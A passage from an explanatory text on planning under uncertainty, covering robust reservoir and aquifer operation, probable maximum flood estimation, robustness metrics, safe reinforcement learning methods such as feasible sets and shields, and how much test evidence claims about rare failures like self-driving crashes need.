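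The probability that corresponds to $\theta$ depends on the distribution of the total recharge. If the distribution is normal, the total is more than three standard deviations below average about once in 700 cases. Without any assumption about the distribution, Cantelli's inequality allows up to one case in ten. The planner can use the set without choosing between these figures, but the safety of the policy still depends on which is closer to the truth.

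The robust model is also small, with only 111 variables. A stochastic program that plans for every ten-year sequence of recharge, with five possible values each year, would have about 37 million. Housh and colleagues also re-solved the robust model each year with the current water levels. In a five-year test, this lowered the mean cost from $451 million to $418 million, and reliability stayed at 99.9%.

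*Robust stochastic optimization for reservoir operation* (Pan, Housh and colleagues, 2015) applied robust optimisation to hydropower. The policies are piecewise linear decision rules, like the more flexible rules on the Gatineau river. The planner chooses the number of pieces, and more pieces give a better approximation. The method solves the problem repeatedly because electricity production is not a linear function of storage and release.

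On the historical inflows of a single reservoir, the robust policy did as well as a form of stochastic dynamic programming that takes its inflow scenarios directly from the historical record. It did better on artificial inflows with the same averages, variances and correlations as the historical ones, probably because the other policy had adapted to the particular sequence of wet and dry periods in the record. Results were similar for a system of several reservoirs that also supplied water.

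On the Gatineau itself, Gauvin and colleagues also tried sets larger and smaller than the one behind their bounds on flood risk, with less encouraging results. With much larger sets, no policy could meet all the operating limits, as at Eupen. With small sets, the model predicted small floods, but the resulting policies did poorly on realistic inflows outside the set. For sizes in between, they found no clear link between the size of the set and how well the policies coped with inflows outside it.

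They also found that planning for the worst case could make even the worst cases worse. At the Baskatong reservoir, the policies that minimised the largest possible flood volume often had higher simulated flood volumes than policies that minimised the mean or CVaR. This was true of the average over all runs and of the average over the worst runs, however small the tail. A likely cause is that the few inflows that did most of the damage lay outside the set. (The order was often different at other points on the river.)

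Another possible cause is that a worst-case objective measures only the worst case. If two policies do equally badly there, the computer may pick either, even if one is far better on every other inflow. The suggestion from Lake Como would avoid this, because it uses the average to choose among the policies that pass the worst-case test.

A fixed set also does not reflect what the operator learns during the season. Gauvin, Delage and Gendreau (2016) therefore update the set as new inflow data arrive. After two weeks of rapid snowmelt, it can contain higher inflows for the following days than it did at the start of spring.

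### The probable maximum flood

Overtopping can destroy a dam, and a spillway built for the worst flood on record may be too small for a future flood. For dams above populated areas, engineers in the United States and many other countries design for the *probable maximum flood*. They derive it from the *probable maximum precipitation*, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area in a given time.

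To estimate this depth, meteorologists collect records of the largest storms observed in the region. They scale up each storm's rainfall to what it might have produced with the moistest air that could occur there. Suppose a storm dropped 300 millimetres of rain when the air held 50 millimetres of water, and the air in this region can hold 70. The scaled storm drops $300\times 70/50=420$ millimetres. They then model each scaled storm over the river basin above the dam, if such a storm could plausibly occur there, and take the highest rainfall depths. Engineers add unfavourable ground conditions, such as soaked soil or melting snow, and calculate the resulting flood.

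This set of cases is more demanding than the historical record, but it still depends on which storms have been observed and how far meteorologists are willing to move them. A new storm can raise the estimate, which should not happen if the estimate is a true physical maximum. In 1999 Koutsoyiannis re-examined the data behind a widely used statistical shortcut for estimating probable maximum precipitation and found no evidence of an upper limit. The shortcut's estimates corresponded to rainfall expected about once in 60,000 years.

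In 2024 the US National Academies proposed to stop defining probable maximum precipitation as an upper bound. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* defines it instead as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, for a specified period of climate. The period matters because warmer air can hold more water. In the longer term, the Academies' committee wants meteorologists to estimate these depths and their uncertainty from storms simulated by detailed climate models.

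The proposal turns a worst-case constraint into a chance constraint with a very small risk level, which makes the remaining risk visible. Suppose 10,000 dams can each pass a flood that has a one in 100,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. On average, one of these dams will face a larger flood every ten years. An owner who thinks of the design flood as a physical maximum would expect this never to happen, and might see no need for an evacuation plan.

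A century or so of rainfall records is too short to measure a probability of one in 100,000. The estimate has to come from a statistical curve or a climate model, and different choices can give very different rainfall depths. The old method is no better in this respect, because it also extrapolates far beyond the records, and it gives no error range.

### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

For some decisions, planners cannot agree on even rough probabilities. A reservoir may have to serve for another seventy years, during which its inflow will depend on the climate, and demand for its water on population, farming and politics. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what will happen to it, or how much different outcomes matter.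 Planners can still list plausible futures, but they can't rank them by likelihood.

A policy that does well across such a list is robust, but there are several ways to measure robustness. Suppose three policies have the following yearly costs in three possible climates.

| | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetter climate | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Unchanged climate | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Drier climate | 90 | 60 | 65 |
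| Average cost | **36.7** | 60 | 43.3 |
| Highest cost | 90 | **60** | 65 |
| Highest regret | 30 | 50 | **25** |

A policy's *regret* is its cost minus the cost of the best policy in the same climate. In the drier climate, for example, Y is best, so X has a regret of 90 − 60 = 30.

Each policy is the most robust by one of the measures. Weighting all climates equally favours X. Planning for the worst climate favours Y, although Y costs six times as much as X in the other two climates. Minimising the highest regret favours Z, which is always close to the best policy, though it is not the best in any climate. Planners could also count the climates in which a policy's cost is acceptable. If costs up to 60 are acceptable, Y passes in all three climates, and X and Z pass in two each. If the limit is 30, X passes in two, Z in one and Y in none.

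McPhail and colleagues show that all these measures follow the same three steps. The planner first decides whether to use the costs themselves, convert them into regrets, or only record whether they are acceptable. The planner then selects which scenarios count, for example all of them or just the worst. Finally, the planner combines the selected values into one number, such as their mean or variance. Two measures can disagree because they differ in any of these steps. The choice of scenarios largely reflects how much risk the planner will accept.

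The disagreement also occurs outside invented examples. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2015 comparison by Herman and colleagues in which two measures based on regret tended to agree, but the choice between measuring regret and counting acceptable outcomes could change which option came out best. Lempert and Collins, however, had found in 2007 that three different approaches led to similar results. McPhail and colleagues used three cases to test their own explanation of when measures agree: water supply for Adelaide in Australia, flood protection on an invented river modelled on the Rhine, and the operation of Lake Como. They conclude that agreement depends on how similar the measures are and on how the options perform across the scenarios.

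*Info-gap* analysis measures how far reality can depart from a best estimate before a given policy fails, so the planner doesn't have to choose the size of the uncertainty set. In the system that Housh and colleagues studied, the smaller aquifer starts with 60 million cubic metres and has an expected recharge of 400 million over ten years. A plan to pump 380 million leaves a margin of 80 million, or 3.1 standard deviations of the ten-year recharge, while a plan to pump 430 million leaves 30 million, or 1.2 standard deviations. The planner can compare these margins with the extra cost of desalination.

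The result depends on how accurate the best estimate is. If the true average recharge is 36 million a year instead of 40, the more cautious plan's margin is half as large. *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, 2016) therefore contrasts info-gap, as a local method, with robust optimisation, which it uses to judge policies over the whole range of futures.

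The suitable measure depends on what the people responsible want to avoid. The manager at Lake Como wanted to prevent a repeat of the worst years, so he would look at the highest cost. An operator who expects criticism in hindsight, like the one who drained flood space at Lake Mendocino just before a record drought, has more reason to look at regret. A water company that runs many reservoirs in different climates may do best with the average, since good results in one place can offset bad ones elsewhere.

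## Every-step and worst-case limits for learned policies

*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, illustrates rules that apply at every step, whatever happened earlier in the run, with a robot that should let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. The manager of Lake Como wanted similar protection for the main square. His engineers could provide it because they knew the lake's mass balance and had a list of five bad years. Designers of learned policies often have neither a reliable model nor an obvious list of bad cases, so they use several substitutes, which guarantee quite different things.

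### Three guarantees

Words like "robust" and "worst case" cover at least three guarantees in this literature. Suppose that a state $s$ is safe when $h(s)\le 0$.

An *almost-sure every-step limit* assumes one known random model. Every run has to stay safe from start to finish with probability one:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(h(s_t)\le 0\ \text{for all } t\big)=1$$

A *limit against bounded disturbances* ignores probabilities. The policy has to stay safe under every sequence of disturbances from a set $W$, such as all gusts of wind up to a certain strength:

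$$h(s_t)\le 0\quad\text{for all } t \text{ and all } w_0,w_1,\dots\in W$$

A *robust expected-cost limit* uses a set $\mathcal P$ of random models. The average cost has to stay within the limit under each of them:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}[C]\;\le\; d$$

The every-step limits are practically the same if $W$ contains exactly the disturbances that the random model can produce. They differ when the noise has no upper bound, as with a normal distribution, because engineers then have to choose a bound for $W$. If they choose three standard deviations, only 0.27% of disturbances fall outside $W$, but a run of 500 independent steps has a 74% chance of containing at least one. The guarantee then no longer covers the run, though the disturbance may do no harm.

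The robust expected-cost limit is much weaker than its name suggests, because it takes the worst case only over models and still averages over runs, so good runs can offset crashes. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1,000 and nothing else has a cost. The simulator gives a crash probability of 1% per run, and the designers allow for an error of one percentage point, so their set contains every probability from 0 to 2%. The highest expected cost is 20, which meets a limit of 25. Yet the robot crashes in one run out of fifty under the worst model, and in one out of a hundred if the simulator is exactly right. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to these models, treats rewards the same way, maximizing a worst-case return that is an average over runs.

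### The braking car

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the *safe set*, the states that currently satisfy the limits, from the *feasible set*, the states from which a policy will also satisfy them in future. For example, a car that has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time is in the safe set but not the feasible set.

For a car approaching a fixed obstacle, *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the largest possible feasible set by a formula. If $v$ is the speed, $x$ the distance to the obstacle and $a$ the strongest possible deceleration, the car can stop in time when

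$$v^2\le 2\,a\,x$$

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a deceleration of 10 m/s², at which a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 20 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 80 metres. A policy that never brakes harder than 5 m/s² needs 40 metres at 20 m/s, so its feasible set is smaller.

Most systems have no such formula, but a recursion can replace it. Let $l(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, here the distance to the obstacle, and let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) uses this version:

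$$V(s)=\min\Big[\,l(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the policy always takes the best action for safety. If $V(s)$ is positive, state $s$ is feasible. Researchers call this kind of calculation *reachability analysis*.

Suppose every second the driver either keeps the speed or reduces it by 10 metres per second. A stationary car at distance $x$ has $V=x$. A car at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres while it brakes to a stop, so $V=x-5$. Waiting another second before braking would give $x-15$. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 15 metres in the first second of braking and slows to 10 metres per second, so $V=(x-15)-5=x-20$. A car 15 metres away at this speed has $V=-5$, and no action can prevent a collision.

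This is dynamic programming again, with the smallest margin in place of the average benefit. The daily storage limits at Lake Como are the edges of a feasible set too. To protect against disturbances, the recursion assumes the worst $w$ after each action:

$$V(s)=\min\Big[\,l(s),\;\max_a\min_{w\in W} V\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big]$$

If a wet road can reduce the deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop instead of 20. An almost-sure limit also requires 40 metres if the grip varies at random between its dry and wet values, because a random sequence of grip values can come arbitrarily close to the worst one.

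Outside the feasible set, every action violates the limit, so the limit cannot be used to choose between actions. *FAITH* (2026) instead minimises the peak harm in those states. For the car 15 metres from the obstacle, full braking reduces the speed at impact from 20 to 10 metres per second.

### Learning the feasible set

Computing $V$ for every state takes a model and a table, and the table becomes unmanageable for a robot with dozens of sensor readings. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, train a neural network to estimate feasibility from experience instead. Their function is

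$$F(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation and $\gamma$ is 0.97 in their experiments. A violation that is certain to happen in 10 steps gives a value of 0.74, and one in 100 steps gives 0.05. The value is zero only if a violation has zero probability. With $c(s)=1$ in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the network can learn from one step at a time:

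$$F(s)=c(s)+\big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s')\big]$$

Requiring $F(s)=0$ would in theory give the almost-sure every-step limit, but the network's estimates are positive almost everywhere, so Yang and colleagues count a state as feasible if its value is at most 0.1. This weakens the limit considerably. A state with a 10% chance of a violation at the next step, and no risk after that, has a value of 0.097 and counts as feasible. A state also counts as feasible if a violation is certain but at least 76 steps away.

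The training signal also fades as the policy gets safer, as it does with chance constraints. The paper calls this the *safety paradox*, and a random walk illustrates it. Suppose a robot is ten steps from a hazard, and each move takes it one step closer with probability $p$ and one step away otherwise. With $p=0.9$, it reaches the hazard after 12.5 moves on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. With the safer value of 0.6, it takes 50 moves on average, but the standard deviation is 35. The same number of runs then gives a much less precise estimate of when a violation will occur. (The published formula squares the number of steps to the hazard where it should not, which makes the variance ten times too large here. The trend is the same.)

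The paper's theorem shows only that an upper bound on the relative error rises, not that the error itself does. But the proposed remedy reduced the measured errors on four tasks. It uses a second policy that tries to cause violations while otherwise behaving much like the main one. When more than 95% of recent states count as feasible, the second policy collects half of the data, and the algorithm reweights its data to correct for the difference in behaviour.

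Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated tasks with a cost limit of zero. For the last tenth of training, the table shows the average number of unsafe steps per run, followed by the reward.

| Task | Lagrangian method | Feasibility function alone | With the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 0.09, 14.7 | 0.61, 26.5 | 0.09, 25.8 |
| Point robot, push a box | 2.27, 14.5 | 0.78, 19.1 | 0.44, 22.7 |
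| Hopping robot, speed limit | 84.4, 1,585 | 2.23, 2,948 | 0.33, 3,119 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.10, 5,213 | 0.09, 5,351 | 0.01, 5,270 |

SteinGate had a reward of only 9.8 on a similar goal-reaching task, even with a far looser limit, although differences in the base algorithm or task settings may explain part of the gap. Learning the feasible set may therefore avoid much of the reward loss that seemed to come with controlling the worst runs.

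The method still produces some violations, and an average of 0.09 unsafe steps per run could mean one unsafe step in 9% of runs, or 90 unsafe steps in one run out of a thousand. It also causes extra violations during training, so training should happen in a simulator. The survey separates methods that are safe only after training from those that are also safe during it, and a robot that learns in a real workshop needs the second kind.

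### Shields

A *shield*, or safety filter, checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the shield is correct, unsafe proposals are never carried out. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a method in which a second network estimates the danger of each proposed action, and the program draws new actions until one has an acceptable estimate. The survey notes that errors in this network weaken the guarantee. For example, a filter for the braking car that overestimates the grip by 50% would start braking 13 metres before the obstacle instead of the 20 it needs.

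Shields with a formal guarantee usually require exact transition probabilities, which designers rarely have. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use recorded transitions to build a set of transition models that contains the true one with high confidence. Their shield limits the probability of a violation under every model in the set, including the worst. This chance constraint therefore falls between the every-step limits and the robust expected-cost limit.

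It begins with $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the violation probability if the policy does its best and the model is the worst in the set. The value is 1 in unsafe states. Elsewhere it satisfies

$$\beta(s)\;\ge\;\min_a\,\max_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\beta(s')\big]$$

During a run, the shield tracks a *violation budget*, the probability of a violation that it can still allow. Each possible next state gets its own budget, which must be at least the value of $\beta$ in that state. The shield permits a choice of action only if the worst-case average of these new budgets does not exceed the current one.

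Suppose the risk budget is 10%. A shortcut leads to either a dry corridor, where the bound on risk is 5%, or a wet one, where it is 25%. In the records, the corridor was wet 20% of the time, so the estimated risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. A shield that used this estimate would permit the shortcut. But if the data are also compatible with a 30% probability of a wet corridor, the risk could be 11%, and the robust shield does not let the policy always take the shortcut. If the alternative is a detour with a worst-case risk of 2%, the policy may take the shortcut with a probability of up to 89%. Once more data reduce the highest plausible probability of a wet corridor to 25%, the policy may always take the shortcut.

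Allowing such mixtures avoids the needless loss in the two-action example from *PROSH*, where blocking the risky action outright would have left no reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, for a finite system, their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under all models in the set. In their experiments, reward improved as more data narrowed the set, while a shield based on single estimates sometimes broke the safety limit.

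The confidence applies only to the system that produced the data. If someone later polishes the floor, the true probabilities may lie outside the set, no matter how many transitions the designers recorded beforehand. If $\beta$ exceeds the permitted probability at the start, the shield cannot certify any policy.

### Spending a budget

Some costs do little harm until they add up. A motor may tolerate a certain total amount of overheating, for instance, but no more. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the unspent part of such an allowance to the state, so the policy can become more careful as it runs out. Leaving out discounting, the remaining budget $z_t$ follows the rule

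$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t,\qquad z_0=d$$

The reserve $z_t$ works like water in a reservoir with no inflow. It carries the same information as the accumulated cost tracked for a chance constraint. The policy minimises the expected total of the task's ordinary costs, but the cost at each step becomes infinite once $z_t$ is negative. If any policy has a finite expected total, the best policy must therefore stay within the budget with probability one.

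An algorithm cannot train with infinite costs, so it uses a large number $n$ instead. This turns the strict limit back into a finite penalty, like Askew's. With $n=200$, a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding the budget on the last step adds only 0.2 to the expected cost, so a policy that can reduce its other costs by 0.5 by taking that risk will take it. A very large $n$ does not solve the problem either. When Sootla and colleagues raised $n$ from 0 to 100, fewer runs went over the budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large values cause numerical problems in training.

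The comparison used five trained policies per method, each tested on 100 runs. In a pendulum swing-up task, all runs with the budget method stayed within the limit, while the Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation exceeded it in some runs. In a navigation task with a budget of 20, the budget method went over in a few runs, while the other two did so regularly. The budget method's average task performance was worse, mainly because of a few runs in which the policy prioritised safety over the task.

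A limit on the mean can be misleading even without randomness in the system. On a double pendulum, the standard methods learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and met the limit on average. Including the budget in the state also lets users change the limit after training. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within limits of 40 and 80 better than one trained only with a budget of 60.

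Nothing in this method prevents the policy from spending the whole budget in a few steps. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads it out with a shield. If $B$ is the total budget, $C_t$ the cost so far and $T$ the length of the run, the shield accepts an action only if its cost is at most

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}$$

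and otherwise replaces it with a safer one. In heavy or rapidly changing traffic, it multiplies this threshold by a factor below 1. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the first half of the run costs only 2, the threshold rises to 8/50 = 0.16. Apart from the adjustment for traffic, it can fall only if an action costs more than the threshold allowed.

The rule keeps the cost of every run within budget, not just the average cost. With $k$ steps left, an accepted action uses at most $1/k$ of the remaining budget, so the remainder never becomes negative. This is guaranteed only if the cost estimates are correct and every state has a replacement action below the threshold. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres from an obstacle, has no such action if the threshold rules out collisions. The shield checks only the cost of the next action, so it could have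 let the car get into this position.

The rising threshold can allow costs late in a run that it would have blocked earlier. If the first 99 steps have zero cost, the last one may have a cost of 10. If each violation has a cost of 1 and the budget is 2, the shield blocks all violations until the last two steps of the run and then allows one in each. The rule therefore makes more sense for a cost that rises gradually as danger approaches, such as the one Tomashevskiy bases on the distance to other vehicles.

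In four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same policy, trained without a safety limit and run without a shield. The experiment shows that having a shield helps, but without a comparison with a fixed threshold, it doesn't show whether adjusting the shield to the remaining budget helps. Some tables also seem to be mixed up, which makes the exact size of the improvement doubtful. For merging traffic, the unshielded policy has collision rates of 0.1231 and 0.1992 in one table and minimum distances of 12.31 and 19.92 in another, with identical standard deviations.

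### Training against the worst model

*Robust CMDPs* apply the robust expected-cost limit to policies that learn in a simulator. The usual set contains, for each state and action, every distribution of the next state within a distance $\rho$ of the simulator's distribution $P^0$:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\big\{P:\;D(P,P^0_{s,a})\le\rho\big\}$$

The worst model can combine the most harmful distribution from every state, much as the engineers at Eupen combined the driest January with the driest February. This is pessimistic, since an error in the simulator's friction would probably affect all states similarly, but it keeps the problem manageable. Without such an assumption, even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

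The Lagrangian method is unreliable here because the worst model changes with the policy and may differ between the task and the safety cost. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, minimise a different quantity:

$$\min_\pi\;\max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\;J_C(\pi)-d\Big\}$$

$J_0$ is the cost of doing the task badly and $J_C$ is the safety cost, each under its own worst model. When the safety cost is too far above the limit, the second term is larger and the program reduces the safety cost. Otherwise, it improves task performance. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to safety. With the main experiments' discount factor of 0.99 and $\lambda$ of 50, the theory allows the best policy to exceed the limit by up to 4 units. Proving full compliance would require a $\lambda$ of at least 200.

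The method nevertheless met the limit in a small test with a swimmer who moves between six islands, where its cost was 42.2 and the limit was 42.5. An earlier robust method, EPIRC-PGS, earned about a fifth more reward but had costs between 44.8 and 48.1.

A second test used a cart that has to balance a pole. After training, Ganguly and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.04 to each new state. The safety cost was supposed to stay below 200 on average.

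| Method | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained training, not robust | 294.6 | 495.2 |
| New robust method, basic version | 177.8 | 494.8 |
| New robust method, natural gradient | 198.0 | 495.0 |
| Robust version of CRPO, an older method | 213.5 | 488.1 |
| EPIRC-PGS | 53.8 | 114.8 |

Robust training can protect against a slightly wrong simulator with almost no loss of reward, and in this test it cut the constraint cost by up to 40%. EPIRC-PGS had the lowest constraint cost, but it failed to balance the pole and its runs ended early. The results do not show how many runs exceeded 200. The robust policies were also tested at the noise level they had trained for, so it is unclear how well they would perform with more noise.

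Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) show in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* that a robust policy may need to remember what has happened in the run. In a slightly adapted version of their example, a robot first passes through one of two rooms at random. One room gives it a reward point and the other a safety point. In the last room, it chooses which kind of point to collect, and it needs an average of at least one safety point per run. A policy with memory picks the kind it lacks, so it always ends up with one of each.

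A policy without memory has to choose the safety point with a fixed probability. If each room is equally likely, a probability of one half gives the same averages. But if the designers know only that the probability of each room lies between 40% and 60%, the policy has to choose the safety point 60% of the time in case the safety room comes up only 40% of the time. In the worst case for reward, it earns only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 points. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that adding the remaining safety requirement to the state is enough to avoid this loss. In this example, this also ensures that every run meets the requirement, although the limit applies only to the average.

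### Too many cases or too few

All these methods depend on which conditions the designers consider possible. Suppose a self-driving car can see 50 metres ahead. If the road always allows a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², the car can drive at up to 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h) and still stop in time. If the designers include ice, which allows only 1 m/s², the limit falls to 10 metres per second. If they include a complete loss of grip, the car is not allowed to move at all. A parked car complies but is useless, and on a motorway it would also be unsafe. Eupen's rule at the 99% level failed in a similar way, because even a full reservoir was not enough.

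With unbounded noise, there may be no policy that is safe with probability one. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason for allowing a small probability of violation. This can leave the policy with actions it is allowed to take, but the designers then have to estimate that probability.

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to consider a smaller set of models. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes worst-case analysis as overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and points to methods that consider only part of the set and average over it. These methods give up the guarantee for the models they leave out. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) keeps the guarantee for the whole set. Its example is a drone flying in wind, where the wind does not adapt to the drone's policy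 to cause the most trouble. Among the policies with the best worst-case return, the paper looks for one that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other does at least as well under every model and better under some. This avoids needlessly poor performance under the other models without reducing the worst-case return, but it does not help if the worst case itself forces the car to stay parked.

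A set that is too small is more dangerous because the policy appears to work. The theory of Ganguly and colleagues assumes that any event possible under a model in the set has some probability in the simulator. Sets defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of distance, always meet this condition. Such a set can include models in which a skid is ten times as likely as in the simulator, but if the simulator has no skids, neither does any model in the set, however large the radius. The car whose controller is based on a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² and that drives at 22 metres per second would pass every test on the roads its designers had in mind. On ice, it would brake for an obstacle 50 metres ahead and still hit it at 20 metres per second.

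## How much evidence a claim about rare failures needs

A car can pass every test by luck, even on the roads it was designed for, because 100 test runs will usually miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Engineers therefore need to know how many runs without a failure justify a claim that failures are rare, and what else they can try when they can't do that many.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The probability of no failure in $n$ runs is then $(1-p)^n$. A clean record is unlikely if $p$ is high, and statisticians usually rule out every $p$ that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

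$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This is the *rule of three*. After 100 clean runs, the failure probability could still be 3%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations with no deaths or complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the usual margin of error is useless here. It is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share of failures, so with no failures it is zero, even after only ten runs.

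The risk level of 1 in 10,000 is how often the policy may fail. The 95% confidence means that a policy failing at least that often would pass the test at most 5% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of clean runs needed from 30,000 to 46,000, whereas a risk level ten times lower increases it to 300,000.

The test also often rejects good policies. A policy that fails once in 20,000 runs is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Engineers can plan a test that allows one or two failures, but it needs about 47,000 runs for one and 63,000 for two. They also can't test many policies and keep whichever passes, because out of twenty policies that each fail once in 10,000 runs, one will on average pass the original test.

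Passing also does not mean that the policy is safe with a probability of 95%. Suppose a policy is either good, failing once in 100,000 runs, or bad, failing once in 1,000, and has just completed 3,000 clean runs. Engineers who initially thought both equally likely should now put the probability of a bad policy at 5%. If they had started at 90%, because most similar policies were bad, it should still be 32%. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* takes this approach to cars. Because cars are always developed with many precautions, the contributor asks how much test driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have.

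### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the calculation to self-driving cars, with a mile in place of a run. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover

$$\frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

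without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. The fleet could drive those in two months.

These are minimum distances, since real cars will sometimes have a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. A larger improvement would take far fewer miles to demonstrate. If the death rate were a fifth of the human rate, a test that allowed two deaths would have an 87% chance of success after about 580 million miles.

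Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. It publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
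|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The evidence for injuries is strong. Chance alone could hardly explain 183 crashes when about a thousand were expected. Even for serious injuries, a count of three is compatible with a true average of at most about nine, far below 58. The comparison depends on Waymo's correction for minor human crashes that nobody reports to the police, but an independent study supports the result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

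The same distance provides much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo's table combines with serious injuries. The record contains at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. Highways News' *San Francisco* calls the Waymo entirely blameless. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing (2025). A second vehicle then struck the rider, who died.

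At the national death rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to three deaths on average. Two deaths over that distance are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate, and also with a rate far below the human one. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways. It also counts a death once even if two cars were involved, while a tally of Waymo's crashes includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars.

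The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate plausible, but engineers can't apply the same 95% reduction to deaths. By Waymo's definition, both fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones. For human drivers, the national death rate would suggest about one death for every twenty serious crashes. Three crashes are too few to establish a ratio, but a careful driver may well avoid causing crashes and still be involved in ones that other people cause.

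The mileage total also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this objection in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The rule of three assumes the same failure probability in every trial, which *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls "invariance of everything". Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. If only those miles counted as evidence about the current software, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 6 deaths per 100 million miles even if none had occurred, more than five times the human rate.

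A running total can also hide a change for the worse. If the injury rate had tripled in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 76%. The change would be noticeable in the figures for those months alone, because their fifty million miles should contain about 34 injury crashes at the old rate and 100 at the new one. But that is far too few miles to detect a tripled death rate. Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so discarding all earlier miles would be excessive, but each update needs an argument that the old evidence still applies.

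### Stretching a river's record

Dam engineers have even less data, because a river has only one highest flood a year. Suppose a dam has gone 80 years without an overflow, a record about as long as the one Houck and Datta used for the Gunpowder River. By the rule of three, the yearly probability of an overflow could still be nearly 4%. Yet engineers routinely estimate the *1,000-year flood*, which has a yearly probability of 0.1%. About 92% of 80-year records don't contain a flood that large.

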